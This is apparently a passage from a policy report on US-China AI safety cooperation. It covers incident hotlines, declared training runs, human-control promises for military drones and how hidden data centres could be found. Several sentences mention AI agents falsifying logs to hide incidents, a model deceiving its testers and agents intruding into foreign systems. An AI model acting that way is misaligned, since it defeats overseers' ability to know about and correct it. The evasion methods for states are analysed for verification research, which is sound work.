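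Neither incident involved a rival of the United States. If the agents had entered sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that China was not under attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how Washington could have done so.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that to set up a notification system, each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and each would probably assign technical staff to the job. Triolo also thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

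No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"). Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. A White House accord with AI companies commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it includes no duty to notify regulators and no deadline for doing so. An American official might therefore learn of an incident only if the company volunteered the information or an intelligence agency happened to notice.

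The Chinese government has more power over its companies, and more detailed rules for them, than the US government has. Its cyberspace regulator recently began requiring safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin find that several ministries and agencies share supervision, and that China has no central body of AI safety specialists. The American equivalent of such a body, in the Commerce Department, has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the British one, and has no power to make companies cooperate. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the officials who understand the models are not the ones who can give orders.

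The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to choose. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would produce few false alarms, but the warning would come after the damage. Triolo suggests a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. This would give earlier warning but lead to many more reports, each revealing a little more to the other side about what a company's agents can do.

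A threshold based on a model's capabilities would apply even earlier, perhaps before any incident, but the United States keeps its own measure secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Officials use a benchmark to decide which models are dangerous enough to need this review. The benchmark is classified because publishing it could reveal how American agencies conduct cyber operations. Officials would presumably be even less willing to share it with China.

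Secrecy also affects what a warning can contain. A useful warning explains which systems an agent has reached, how it got in and how to stop it. But those details may reveal an unpatched security hole, and they show what the sender's best models can do. One compromise would be to send only the network addresses and signs of activity that defenders need to block the agent, and nothing about the model behind it.

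### What self-reporting leaves out

Each side reports on itself, so no part of this arrangement is monitoring. A government can withhold an incident from the other side, and a company can hide one from its government. The company may not know an incident has happened, particularly if its agents falsify the logs. The arrangement also covers none of the four subgoals that Baker and colleagues set for verification. A state could run a secret training programme for years without using the channel or breaking any promise it made in September.

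If an agent crosses a border, the government responsible has a good reason to explain quickly, because the victim may well find the intrusion anyway and take it for an attack. The government has much less reason to report an incident that stayed inside one of its own laboratories, such as a model deceiving its testers. Yet that report might be more useful to the other country's developers, who may be about to train a similar model.

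The recipient also has to believe the warning, and a state that had launched a real attack could call it an accident. Suppose the recipient considers accident and attack equally likely before any message arrives. If governments send a warning after 80% of accidents, and attackers send a false one after 60% of attacks, a warning raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 57%. If a warning had to include the means of shutting the agents down, attackers would rarely send one, because doing so would end their own attack. If they sent one after only 10% of attacks, and governments still sent one after 80% of accidents, a warning would raise the probability to 89%. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that negotiators should ask for information that an attacker would not want to give. This may also be the information that an honest government most wants to protect.

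### Hotlines and rules at sea

Journalists have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline, which Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, carried written messages. It let leaders explain their intentions quickly but gave neither side a way to check the other's explanation.

The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline and a telephone link between their defence ministries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds that these channels fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. It proposes that American officials be able to reach Chinese counterparts who understand the technology. A working line also helps only if the other side answers. Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

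The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further, because it included rules. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other so closely that they sometimes collided, and aircraft had been flying low over the other side's decks. The two governments agreed to keep a safe distance, not to simulate attacks, and to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. Their navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement needed no inspectors because the crew of the other ship could see and photograph every breach. An AI intrusion also leaves traces on the victim's computers, but the evidence needed to tell an accident from an attack is usually on servers in the other country.

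China and the United States have a looser maritime arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses this agreement as a model. Its proposal adds subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, and a joint review after each incident.

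The maritime meetings have not been very resilient. Beijing suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A 20-month gap would be serious for an AI channel, because developers might release several generations of models in that time and a misunderstood intrusion would be most dangerous during political tension. But the maritime talks have continued since 2024, and officers from both countries met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit.

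### Declaring training runs in advance

Advance notice has its own precedent in a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead. Each side's early-warning satellites could detect a launch, so it would have noticed if the other had failed to announce one. A training run gives off no such signal. It uses a lot of electricity, but so does a data centre that serves customers.

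The agreement that Daley sets out in War on the Rocks therefore combines notice with records. The United States and China would each declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it began, and would ban runs of that size unless someone had declared them and monitors could follow them. Below that limit, or above it with proper notice, both countries could train whatever they liked. The agreement would work in several steps:

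1. National law obliges laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips.
2. A technical secretariat, which both governments run jointly, receives specified parts of these records.
3. The secretariat compares the records with inventories of chips and with evidence from other monitoring.
4. If they do not match, it requests managed access, meaning an inspection under agreed limits.
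5. If the inspection confirms a significant breach, consequences follow that both governments have agreed in advance.

The third step compares the computing a site could have done with the computing its records account for. Suppose an inventory lists 50,000 H100-equivalents at one site. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, they could perform about $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If the records account for 70% of this, roughly $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP remain unexplained. With a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the gap could hide four illegal runs, and the secretariat should ask to visit. With a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, it would take three such sites working together to hide one. The chips may also have been idle, an innocent explanation that the secretariat would often hear.

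Advance notice of large training runs, if honest, would give a rival much earlier warning than an incident channel would. Notice of a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP on 100,000 chips would give the rival most of a year to prepare for the result.

A state could cheat by training on a secret cluster, which other monitoring would have to find because it would appear in no inventory. It could also divide one run among several companies or countries, keeping each part below the threshold, and the secretariat would have to show that the parts belonged together. Even if nobody cheated, better algorithms would weaken the threshold over time. Daley adds that a real regime would depend on the other countries that host chips and cloud services, although the example includes only two countries.

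### When a leader and a laggard would want warning

Daley assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises. According to Daley, this assumption is reasonable only if both expect AI development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. The burden of an emergency response to a surprise must also outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

A simple calculation shows how this depends on who is ahead. Suppose that a surprise breakthrough is worth $G$ to the state that achieves it. Its rival loses $G$ and also has to spend $m$ on a crash programme to catch up. Let $p$ be the chance that a state could achieve such a surprise if both sides kept their runs secret, and $q$ the chance that its rival could. If mutual warning removes both possibilities, the state should want it when

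$$q\,(G + m) \;\ge\; p\,G$$

If the rivals are evenly matched, $p = q$ and both benefit from warning, because neither has to risk paying for a crash programme. Suppose instead that the leader has a 30% chance of surprising the laggard and the laggard has a 10% chance of surprising the leader. The laggard still wants warning, but the leader wants it only if $m$ is at least twice $G$, meaning that the crash programme would cost at least twice as much as the breakthrough is worth. That is conceivable if the breakthrough brings a brief commercial advantage, but hardly conceivable if it decides the contest between the two countries.

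Trump's public statements closely fit the leader's side of this calculation. After the September summit, he told reporters the United States led by at least a year and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he said "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports. A president who believes both things has little reason to announce training runs to China. Views might change if the American lead shrank or a Chinese laboratory caused an unpleasant surprise.

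China's interest in the agreement is less certain than the formula suggests, because the formula omits what declarations reveal. The secretariat would need an inventory of China's chips. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China, and days before the Shenzhen summit it tightened the rules on Chinese companies using such chips in data centres abroad, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. American officials could learn from an honest inventory which chips had evaded the controls and which suppliers to pursue. Beijing might reasonably want protection against this before it declared anything, and a promise from the secretariat may not be enough.

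### Working on safety without checking it

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, instead recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would meet to compare emerging threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

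Some of these methods could also help a rival build stronger models. Sheehan would accept this when a method clearly improves safety more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If technical exchanges seem too risky, officials could instead discuss their general approach to testing. American officials might also learn from China's experience with its rules for registering and testing models, even though they would reject many of those rules' aims.

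This requires no verification because neither side makes a promise that the other depends on. Sheehan does expect the meetings to produce some evidence, because officials who claim to take a risk seriously will often reveal in a long discussion whether they have thought about it and worked on safeguards. That seems right, but a well-prepared delegation can show that its government understands a risk without showing that its laboratories act on it. The meetings would also reveal nothing about secret projects unknown to the delegates. Still, without any information, each government will tend to assume that the other is ignoring safety, and even weak evidence can correct that.

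Sheehan firmly opposes letting China trade safety promises for looser chip controls, arguing that reluctant safety work will not succeed. This position is sensible for parallel work, but in an agreement like Daley's it rules out the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return for an inventory.

Other researchers are preparing for agreements that would need checking. Chinese and Western researchers jointly wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. The paper uses lessons from past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify. It discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that can be checked, but the promises of September 2026 are not claims of this kind. It also distinguishes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.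 Daley's agreement seems to need elements of all three, since it relies on a secretariat, records that nobody can alter undetected and an inventory of physical chips.

Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. This work could start before any treaty and would address the suspicion that a rival's monitoring device contains a hidden function. They caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more research, testing, and discussion with governments and industry. A joint paper is evidence that experts in both countries can work on the problem together, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

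### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. He told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation, VOA reports. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

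Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past talks between the United States and China turned into airings of grievances, or that unrelated disputes derailed them. Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. In September, the United States accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, and one analyst told CNA that this leaves him less room to deliver on promises to Beijing.

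American aims may be part of the difficulty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes McGuire as wanting safety agreements that place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, and disagrees with this goal. Beijing already suspects that safety talks are meant to hold China back, so it would be unlikely to accept such an agreement.

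The sceptics are convincing about Daley's agreement, under which a confident leader would announce its plans and a mistrustful laggard would list its chips, but less so about the incident channel, because some of what it lacks has little to do with the other country. Congress could require American companies to report serious incidents without needing anything from Beijing. Until it does, Washington may have little to send through the channel even when it wants to warn China. Asia Society expects a modest set of technical exchanges and confidence-building measures to emerge over at least one to two years, probably starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, if each government can assign officials with both knowledge and authority.

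## Promises of human control over military AI

The United States and China have twice agreed that people should stay in charge of military AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The second agreement is an understanding that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. It seems to cover much more than nuclear weapons, but nobody has published a text. Neither agreement gives either side a way to check whether the other is complying.

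### What the leaders promised

The 2024 statement covers a single decision, which very few people have the authority to make, and not the steps that lead up to it. A computer could still interpret the radar data, estimate the chance that an attack is real and recommend a response. A leader who simply accepted the recommendation would arguably still be in control in the statement's sense.

The Shenzhen understanding is broader and vaguer. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same sentence ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The broadest version would require a person's involvement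 in every shot a drone fires, while the narrowest would let a general order an offensive and leave each shot to the drones.

VOA points out that none of the written statements from the summit mentions the understanding, so they do not settle which version Xi accepted. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did agree to a written joint declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

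"Involved" is a vague word too. It could describe a person who picks the target, one who approves a target that software has picked, one who has ten seconds to cancel an attack, or one who only switches the weapon on. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Liao added that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries.

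American diplomats made a similar complaint at the United Nations in 2025. They said that states interpret "human control" differently, and asked for detailed measures instead of a general standard, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Their objection applies equally to what Bessent announced a year later.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The UN talks concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may therefore not know what the weapon will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone does not count as one, and some autonomous weapons use no AI (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

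Diplomats hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Seventy of the 128 supported negotiations on binding rules by September 2026.

That month a group of government experts finished three years of work on the "elements" of a possible agreement. Their report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, and the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The International Committee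 of the Red Cross had urged states to keep those requirements in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The loss of traceability is probably the most serious for monitoring, because unless people can reconstruct why a weapon attacked what it did, they cannot establish afterwards whether a human approved the attack.

The treaty's members met again in November and finished early on the 21st, a day after Bessent's interview. They gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and in October, in a General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

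Even a binding version might not bring in inspectors. The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), leaves each state to review the legality of its own weapons, test them and investigate its own incidents. States could exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The chair also mentioned no international monitoring when describing the September report, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

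Some governments clearly prefer it this way. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form and methods. In the experts' closing session, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate interpreted the report as requiring neither constant direct human control of a weapon nor the sharing of source code or training data.

### Why a drone is harder to check than a data centre

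Harack and colleagues rate whether states could verify several kinds of AI agreement today, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort. The rating for rules about computing in data centres rises from "no" to "yes", while the rating for rules about AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited".

A data centre stays in one place and has space and power for extra equipment. Monitors could install special-purpose devices there and examine samples of its work in a separate facility that both sides had checked. They could also wait for an agreed period before looking, so that any military secrets would be out of date. A drone is harder to monitor because it moves around, has little power or storage to spare, may be out of contact for long periods and may be captured. Harack and colleagues also point out that an adversary could use almost any detail of a weapon's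 design to devise countermeasures.

Software makes promises of human control harder to verify, because a state can show inspectors a compliant drone and load a different program the next day. A treaty could prohibit changes after inspection, but armies update their software often and are unlikely to agree to stop. Inspecting the hardware may not help, since the same camera, processor and firing circuit can be used in a drone that waits for human approval and in one that does not. By contrast, inspectors under the INF Treaty could measure a physical difference between a banned missile and a legal one.

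Giving inspectors access to the code would reveal more, but it would also reveal how the weapon fights. An enemy who learned which shapes the software recognises as a tank could disguise its tanks to avoid detection. Even full access to a complex AI model might not show how it will behave in combat. Help Net Security compares the problem to malware that detects a test environment and stays inactive until it reaches a real target.

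The ratings rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to govern even that secret work in detail.

These assumptions make the favourable verdict on data centres more convincing, because a scheme that works under all four should also work in easier conditions, but they make the verdict on weapons less convincing. Harack and colleagues chose weapons as the most sensitive kind of mobile device, considered mainly rules about the AI inside them, and gave less attention to methods that rely on people and institutions. Their result is strong evidence that detailed rules about a weapon's software would be very hard to verify,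 but much weaker evidence that cruder rules would be.

### A drone that must ask before it fires

Suppose two rivals agree that an armed drone may not fire without human approval. Each has 10,000 drones that find targets with onboard software, send a picture to an operator and wait for the operator to press a button. A small change to the code would let the same drones fire by themselves.

Each side could start by declaring which drones carry weapons, what their software does and at which point a person gives approval. This would reveal little beyond the make-up of the fleet. The declaration would prove nothing by itself, but later evidence might contradict it. If the rival shot down a drone declared to be remotely controlled and found neither a radio receiver nor a control cable in the wreckage, it would know the declaration was false.

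Observers could then watch the drones on a test range. A drone would find a dummy tank, ask for approval and hold its fire when the operator refused. The most useful test would be to cut the radio link, because a drone that fires while out of contact is clearly breaking the rule. But passing these tests would show only that the drone can be set to comply, because the owner knows when observers are present and chooses which software to run that day. The observers would also learn how far away the drone can recognise a tank, how quickly it reacts and how it copes with jamming, which is what they would need to know to defeat it.

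Inspecting a random sample is better against physical cheating. If 5% of the drones had an illegal circuit that let the software fire the weapon directly, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

But if the owner cheats by changing the software after the inspectors leave, all 60 drones will pass, and so would a sample of 6,000. The inspectors would also have to see the electronics in enough detail to trace the firing circuit. Harack and colleagues think such an inspection is technically possible but doubt that states would accept it, because it would probably reveal a lot of information unrelated to the rule.

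Harack and colleagues sketch a way to check a drone's software without reading it. Both sides would first establish that a model obeys the rule, then watch technicians load it onto the drone in a facility that both had examined. The drone would encrypt the model with its own key and produce a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Inspectors could check the fingerprint again later, perhaps even on wreckage, without being able to read the model. As far as Harack and colleagues know, nobody has built the hardware for this. They estimate, very roughly and optimistically, that building it would take several years of focused work. The drone would also have to return to the facility after every update.

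Logs would provide evidence from actual combat. Each drone would record what it saw, when it asked for approval and when the answer came. To prevent later forgery, the army would immediately give its rival a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from the record that reveals nothing about its contents but would no longer match the record if anyone changed it. The army could send these codes in daily or weekly batches to keep the rival from counting its drones, and show the rival the records only after the war. Harack and colleagues credit Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann with proposing an early version of this idea in 2013.

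Opened logs could show how quickly an operator approved strikes, as well as whether someone pressed the button. An operator who approved 600 strikes in an hour would have spent an average of six seconds on each, which would be hard to call control. But the logs would also expose tactics, positions and mistakes, possibly including evidence of war crimes. Software could analyze the logs and report only the result, but somebody would first have to translate the laws of war into tests that a computer can apply. A commitment proves only that nobody changed a record after sending the code, not that the record was true to begin with or that every drone kept one.

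Even if the logs are accurate and the circuits are as declared, they can show only that the drone received an approval signal, which a program at the ground station could have sent. To be sure that a person sent it, monitors would have to watch the control rooms during a war, and no army is likely to allow that. Inspectors might still be able to verify that a drone cannot fire without an outside signal, which is a weaker rule than the one the two sides agreed on. Harack and colleagues note that such a drone is still more limited than a fully independent one, because an enemy can jam the link.

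The drone could instead be built to enforce the rule itself. Consumer satellite-navigation receivers already work this way, shutting down above certain speeds or heights so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. But an army is unlikely to accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle. The owner would also have the list of forbidden behaviour on its own device and could study how to get around it.

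### Rules whose violation is visible

Some military rules, like those in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, cover conduct that the other side can already observe. Two armies could agree, for example, to keep all armed drones at least 50 kilometres from a ceasefire line. Radar would catch many violations, and the rule would expose almost nothing that the rival's sensors do not already pick up. The rule would have to cover remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, because the two look the same on radar. Both armies would therefore give up some weapons near the line that they consider legitimate, and small drones flying low might still go undetected.

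Limits on numbers would work only for weapons that can be counted. Analysts can use satellite images to count large drones parked outside hangars at an airfield, but nobody can count small ones that soldiers assemble from commercial parts and carry in a van. A cap on large drones would restrict how much force a state could place under software control, but it would not show whether the state had done so.

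The GGE on LAWS draft suggests that states limit each autonomous weapon's target types, area, duration and number of attacks. These limits are meant to help commanders anticipate what the weapon will do, but outsiders could also check some of them. Suppose a state declared that one type of drone would operate only inside a marked zone and for no more than two hours. A rival that tracked such a drone outside the zone, or still operating six hours after launch, would have evidence of a violation without seeing any code.

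Limits on targets are harder to check. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Its example of an object outside that category is a bus that has carried soldiers but is back in civilian use by the time of the strike. Survivors can see that a weapon hit a bus, but not whether a person or a machine chose the target, and a state that had broken the rule would blame human error. The ban would be easier to check for a type of weapon that its owner had declared autonomous in advance, but a state that meant to cheat would declare the weapon remotely controlled.

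Under a limit on onboard computing, a weapon's hardware would be evidence of whether a state had complied. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could show that a drone's processor, memory or power supply is too weak for full autonomy, and a rival that recovered the wreckage could confirm this. The limit would have to keep falling as software became more efficient, as would a compute threshold for training. The idea also has little diplomatic support at present, because the UN debate has shifted from what a weapon can do to whether it stays within a responsible human chain of command.

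### What an unchecked promise is worth

A promise that nobody can check is most useful when the state has its own reasons to keep it, as with human control of nuclear weapons. A leader who let software decide on a launch would risk the country's destruction through a technical fault and give up a power that leaders guard closely. Harack and colleagues recount that the United States once shared the technology of permissive action links, locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable without a code, with the Soviet Union to help it centralise control of its arsenal. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons even without inspecting them. When it considered giving similar help to Pakistan, the Pakistani government worried that the devices might let the Americans disable its weapons, and nobody found a way to rule this out.

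The incentives are different for drones. Jamming can cut the link to the operator, and a drone that needs human permission to attack then becomes useless, while an autonomous one can keep fighting. Keeping the promise therefore puts an army at the greatest disadvantage in the middle of a war, when accusations from the other side matter least. An army that kept it in peacetime could still prepare the autonomous software and load it on the first day of fighting. The nuclear promise seems much more likely to be kept during a war than a general promise about drones.

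Even the general promise may have some effect in peacetime. Officials who want human approval built into new weapons can cite it when they write orders and contracts. If a drone strikes the wrong ship, the other government can use the incident channel to ask who approved the attack, and it would learn something even from an evasive answer. The promise would do harm if either side relied on it and prepared less for autonomous attacks, but there is no sign that either has. According to The Straits Times, Bessent presented the understanding as separate from the two countries' competition in AI, which suggests that Washington did not expect to give up much for it.

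Inspections look unlikely for now. VOA reports that Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments could still write down which decisions their promises cover, without admitting inspectors or revealing many secrets. Liao wants them to start with concrete scenarios in which an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. Such a list might at least show whether Trump and Xi had agreed to the same thing.

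## Finding hidden data centres from outside

A state that suspects its rival of secret AI work can start looking without permission. Satellites pass over foreign territory every day, and intelligence services spy on each other whether or not a treaty exists. The United States and the Soviet Union gave satellite monitoring some protection in the SALT I agreement of 1972, in which each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately conceal its missiles from them. An AI agreement could include the same promise and reveal few extra secrets, because each side already photographs the other's territory. How much either side would find depends mainly on the size of the hidden site.

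### A secret site with 100,000 chips

Suppose that a state secretly installs 100,000 H100 chips in one place. Each chip uses about 0.7 kilowatts. Servers, network switches and cooling roughly double that to 1.4 kilowatts, so the site draws about 140 megawatts. Published estimates are close to this figure: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 megawatts, and Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give about 150. If the chips run for 90 days at 40% of a peak of $10^{15}$ operations a second, they perform

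$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}$$

A training run of this size would use about eight times as many FLOP as the American company Meta used to train the largest version of its Llama 3 model, which was one of the biggest training runs behind the AI systems of 2024. It would break two of the four training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, but not the two set at $10^{27}$ FLOP.

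Using newer chips or training with less precise numbers would give the state more computing for each megawatt that outsiders could detect. Nvidia's B200, one generation newer than the H100 of 2022, performs about 2.3 times as many operations and uses about 1.4 times the power. About 44,000 B200s could replace the 100,000 H100s, and the site would then draw roughly 90 megawatts. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the research institute Epoch AI rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in an 8-bit format, almost twice the figure above for 16-bit numbers. A state that trained entirely in 8-bit format might get 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP out of the H100 site in the same 90 days.

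### What satellite images show

A 140-megawatt data centre has many features that are visible from above. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the usual ones: a very large hall with a flat, pale roof, a substation, rows of backup generators along the walls, and clusters of cooling towers with big circular fans. Images at half-metre resolution show most of them. A warehouse can have an equally large roof, but it has loading bays around its edges and little cooling equipment. The features vary between countries; in the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be indoors because of the heat.

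Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that they reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) accepts that cameras cannot see the chips but considers the images good enough to follow construction and roughly estimate capacity. In its two case studies, in the Emirates and Memphis, companies' announcements did not always match what was on the ground. The studies are good evidence that analysts can use satellite images to check a declaration, but weaker evidence that they can find an unannounced site, because the analysts knew where to look.

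Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs tall cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The estimate relies on an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that it assumes nobody has tried to disguise the site.

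The images are affordable. Commercial prices start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million at the lowest rate. Sorting the images is harder. If software examined a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have to check 1,000 false leads to find perhaps a handful of real sites.

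Open-source researchers have located only a small part of the world's AI computing. The 13 large American sites in the first version of Epoch AI's public map held about 15% of the computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its database of more than 500 systems covers 10–20% of the total. Neither project set out to find everything, and intelligence agencies have better sources. But even in the United States, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, state and local laws keep some construction records private. A government trying to hide data centres would publish far less.

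### Heat, on land and under water

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, has published one of an American data centre that shows which rooftop chillers and transformers are running. Ordinary photographs make it harder to tell a working site from an empty building.

A state can spread the heat out, though, and an extreme way to do so is to put the data centre on the seabed. Teague and colleagues calculate that typical coastal currents would carry away the heat of a 200-megawatt cluster there, so the surface would warm by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. A thermal satellite would be unlikely to detect the cluster except in calm or very shallow water.

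Building such a cluster would be much more conspicuous than running it. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a cluster needs. Outsiders can track these ships. Maintenance would also attract attention. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and many of the repairs require someone to unplug and clean parts by hand.

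Teague and colleagues expect a cheating state to prefer an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, sensors that detect digging may not help much with underground sites, because they may not be able to tell a data centre from other underground construction.

### Electricity, customs and bank records

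A data centre uses power at a steady rate day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls with working hours. Anyone who could read a utility's records might therefore pick out the 140-megawatt site quickly. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also have steady demand, so they could look like data centres in those records. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and the largest single sites reach 500 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

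The records belong to the rival's power companies, so an outside state would have to steal them or work from photographs of power lines and substations. Theft is risky because an intrusion into a power company's network looks much like preparation for sabotage. The rival could also keep the site off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for the example site. An off-grid site wouldn't appear in the utility's records, but it would still give off heat.

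Trade records can show who bought the chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or fewer than 500 chips at roughly $30,000 each. The example site would need chips worth about $3 billion, and a purchase that large should leave more traces in customs and bank records. But it can still be hard to identify who owns the buyer. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has such a tangled structure that C4ADS could say only that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Even a complete sales record does not show which building the chips went to.

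Analysts could instead estimate how much computing power a country has, subtract what they can locate, and treat the rest as possibly hidden. The estimates are too rough for this to work well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The difference would fill 13 sites like the one in the example. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also finds wide variation in its estimate of China's total, and recommends that the US government collect information from cloud companies to narrow it.

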